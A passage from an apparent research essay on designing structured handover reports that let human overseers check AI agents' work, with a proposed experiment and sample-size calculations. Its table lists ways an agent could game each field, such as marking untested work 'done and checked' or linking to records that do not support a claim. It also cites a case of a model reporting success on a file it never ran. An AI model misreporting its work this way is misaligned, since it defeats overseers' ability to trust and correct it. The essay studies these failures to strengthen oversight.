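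| Status of each requirement | A single "done" that covers unfinished parts | Trial, for failures the agent can see | Mark untested work "done and checked" | Agent, with software rejecting impossible entries |
| Files not opened | Undisclosed gap in a review | Observation | Write "none" | Software |
| Open items with owners | Forgotten or unassigned work | Observation | Leave an item out, or soften it | Software for unfinished steps, agent for the rest |
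| Doubt with a test | Wrong assumption | Inference | Choose a harmless doubt | Agent |
| Link to a record | Claim that goes beyond its evidence | Trial, with AI readers | Link to a real record that doesn't support the claim | Agent chooses the record, software copies it |
| Question for the overseer | Acceptance without reading | Inference | Ask about something trivial | Software, with fixed wording |

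An agent can break the rule for "done and checked" by changing its work after the check. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. Software can catch this by comparing the delivered file with the version the agent tested, but it can't easily tell whether the test was relevant.

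Having an AI model review the form is a weaker safeguard. In *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026), Claude Sonnet scored three reports against a 28-item checklist and found 96 percent of the items present on average. A human evaluator found 82 percent.

The list of unopened files should never depend on the agent's memory. Software can produce it from the tool outputs, as Smyth and colleagues did. The software should also report the share of each file's lines that appeared in those outputs.

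*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) also supports using logs, but not alone. Thirteen students spent ten minutes running errands in a game set on a hospital-like map, then wrote a handover for the next player. The researchers estimated how much effort each report would save that player and how much its errors would waste. Errors in the students' reports would waste a median of 135.67 units, compared with zero for reports generated from the game's log. But the log didn't record what characters had said, so the log-based reports would save less effort than reports that combined the log with the students' accounts. The combined reports inherited some of the students' mistakes, and their errors would waste a median of 45.67 units.

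A work report could combine both sources too, as long as it marks which entries come from software and which from the agent. A newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, combined the log and the students' reports well without any special structure. But it was summarizing other people's work, so this doesn't show that an agent would report the gaps in its own work as accurately.

Open items can weaken as agents pass them on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether a fixed restriction is preserved when a summary leaves an unresolved approval to the next agent. An AI auditor found a loss of 28.3 percent, but no loss when the next agent received the original status directly. "Supply the test credential by Wednesday" could similarly become "you may want to look at payments". Software should therefore copy blocked items word for word into any later report.

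The case for stating doubts is weaker. The refund question is worth the overseer's time because the answer could stop the release, but an agent could include it and omit a more serious doubt. Software can't fill in this field because the transcript doesn't show what the overseer meant by "the right amount".

Links have better support. Xu and colleagues studied 99 cases in which a report mentioned something without enough detail. The mention alone didn't help AI readers answer questions about it, but adding evidence from the record raised their recovery by 18.9 percentage points. The researchers knew the answers when they chose the evidence, so an agent's own choices would probably help less. Software should show the version, time and result beside each link to make a mismatch easier to spot.

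The clinical format SHARQ, which the American Hospital Association (AHA) describes as similar to SBAR, ends with an opportunity for questions. The question in the release report works partly as a read-back, because the overseer can't answer it with "OK". They could still reply "none of them" without reading further.

### The missing experiment

The main untested question is whether overseers accept fewer false claims when a report has this structure. An experiment could answer it by giving people reports that each contain one known false claim and randomly assigning each person to one of four formats:

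- Free form: ordinary paragraphs.
- Dummy form: headings that don't help with checking, such as the task's name, the tools used and a general summary.
- Structured form: the fields in the release report, without links to records.
- Structured form with evidence: the same fields, with links and the relevant output.

The dummy form would show whether any tidy form makes people more careful. Doctors in the German trial easily recognized the dummy checklist, so this one has to look like a form a company might really use. It should also be about as long as the structured form.

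The reports should come from real agent sessions, and two people should check every claim against the records, as Yang and colleagues did. The experiment should use only claims that the records clearly contradict. The researchers would then write each report in all four formats, with the same facts and the same false claim. In the structured forms, the claim would be marked "done and checked", with a link to the record the agent had relied on.

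All participants should be able to open the full transcript. Each participant should also read some accurate reports, or they may learn to reject everything. The main outcome is the share of false claims that participants accept. The researchers should record how many true claims participants reject and how long participants take.

Suppose people accept 40 percent of false claims in free-form reports. That is plausible, since participants in the layout test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted 35 to 61 percent of wrong answers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 25 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs

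n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.40 − 0.25)² = 149

reports, or about 150. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

This treats every judgment as independent, but a careful person will tend to be careful with every report. If each person reads 10 reports with false claims and their judgments have a correlation of 0.05, the number grows by a factor of

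1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

to about 216 reports per group. That takes 22 people per group, or 88 in all. The total depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Comparison | Correlation | Reports per group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% against 25% | 0.05 | 216 |
| 40% against 25% | 0.20 | 417 |
| 40% against 25%, with a stricter threshold because three forms are compared with free form | 0.05 | 288 |
| 30% against 25% | 0.05 | About 1,800 |

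The last row shows that an experiment with 88 people could miss a modest benefit from adding evidence to the structured form. A small pilot should estimate the correlation first, because 0.05 is only a guess.

The structured form could also make false claims more convincing, so the analysis should test for either a rise or a fall in false claims accepted.

A second experiment would need to test what agents write. Researchers could give the same agent the same tasks with a free-form report, a form it fills in itself, and a form that software partly fills in. Unlike the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, this one should include tasks that succeed and tasks the agent can only partly finish. It should also count undisclosed gaps, which the reader experiment can't do because the structured form requires an entry where the free-form report has nothing.

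Both experiments are needed. Suppose 20 percent of free-form reports contain a false claim and overseers accept 40 percent of those claims, so 8 percent of all reports mislead someone. If a form halves the number of false claims but overseers accept 70 percent of the ones that remain, 7 percent of reports still mislead someone.
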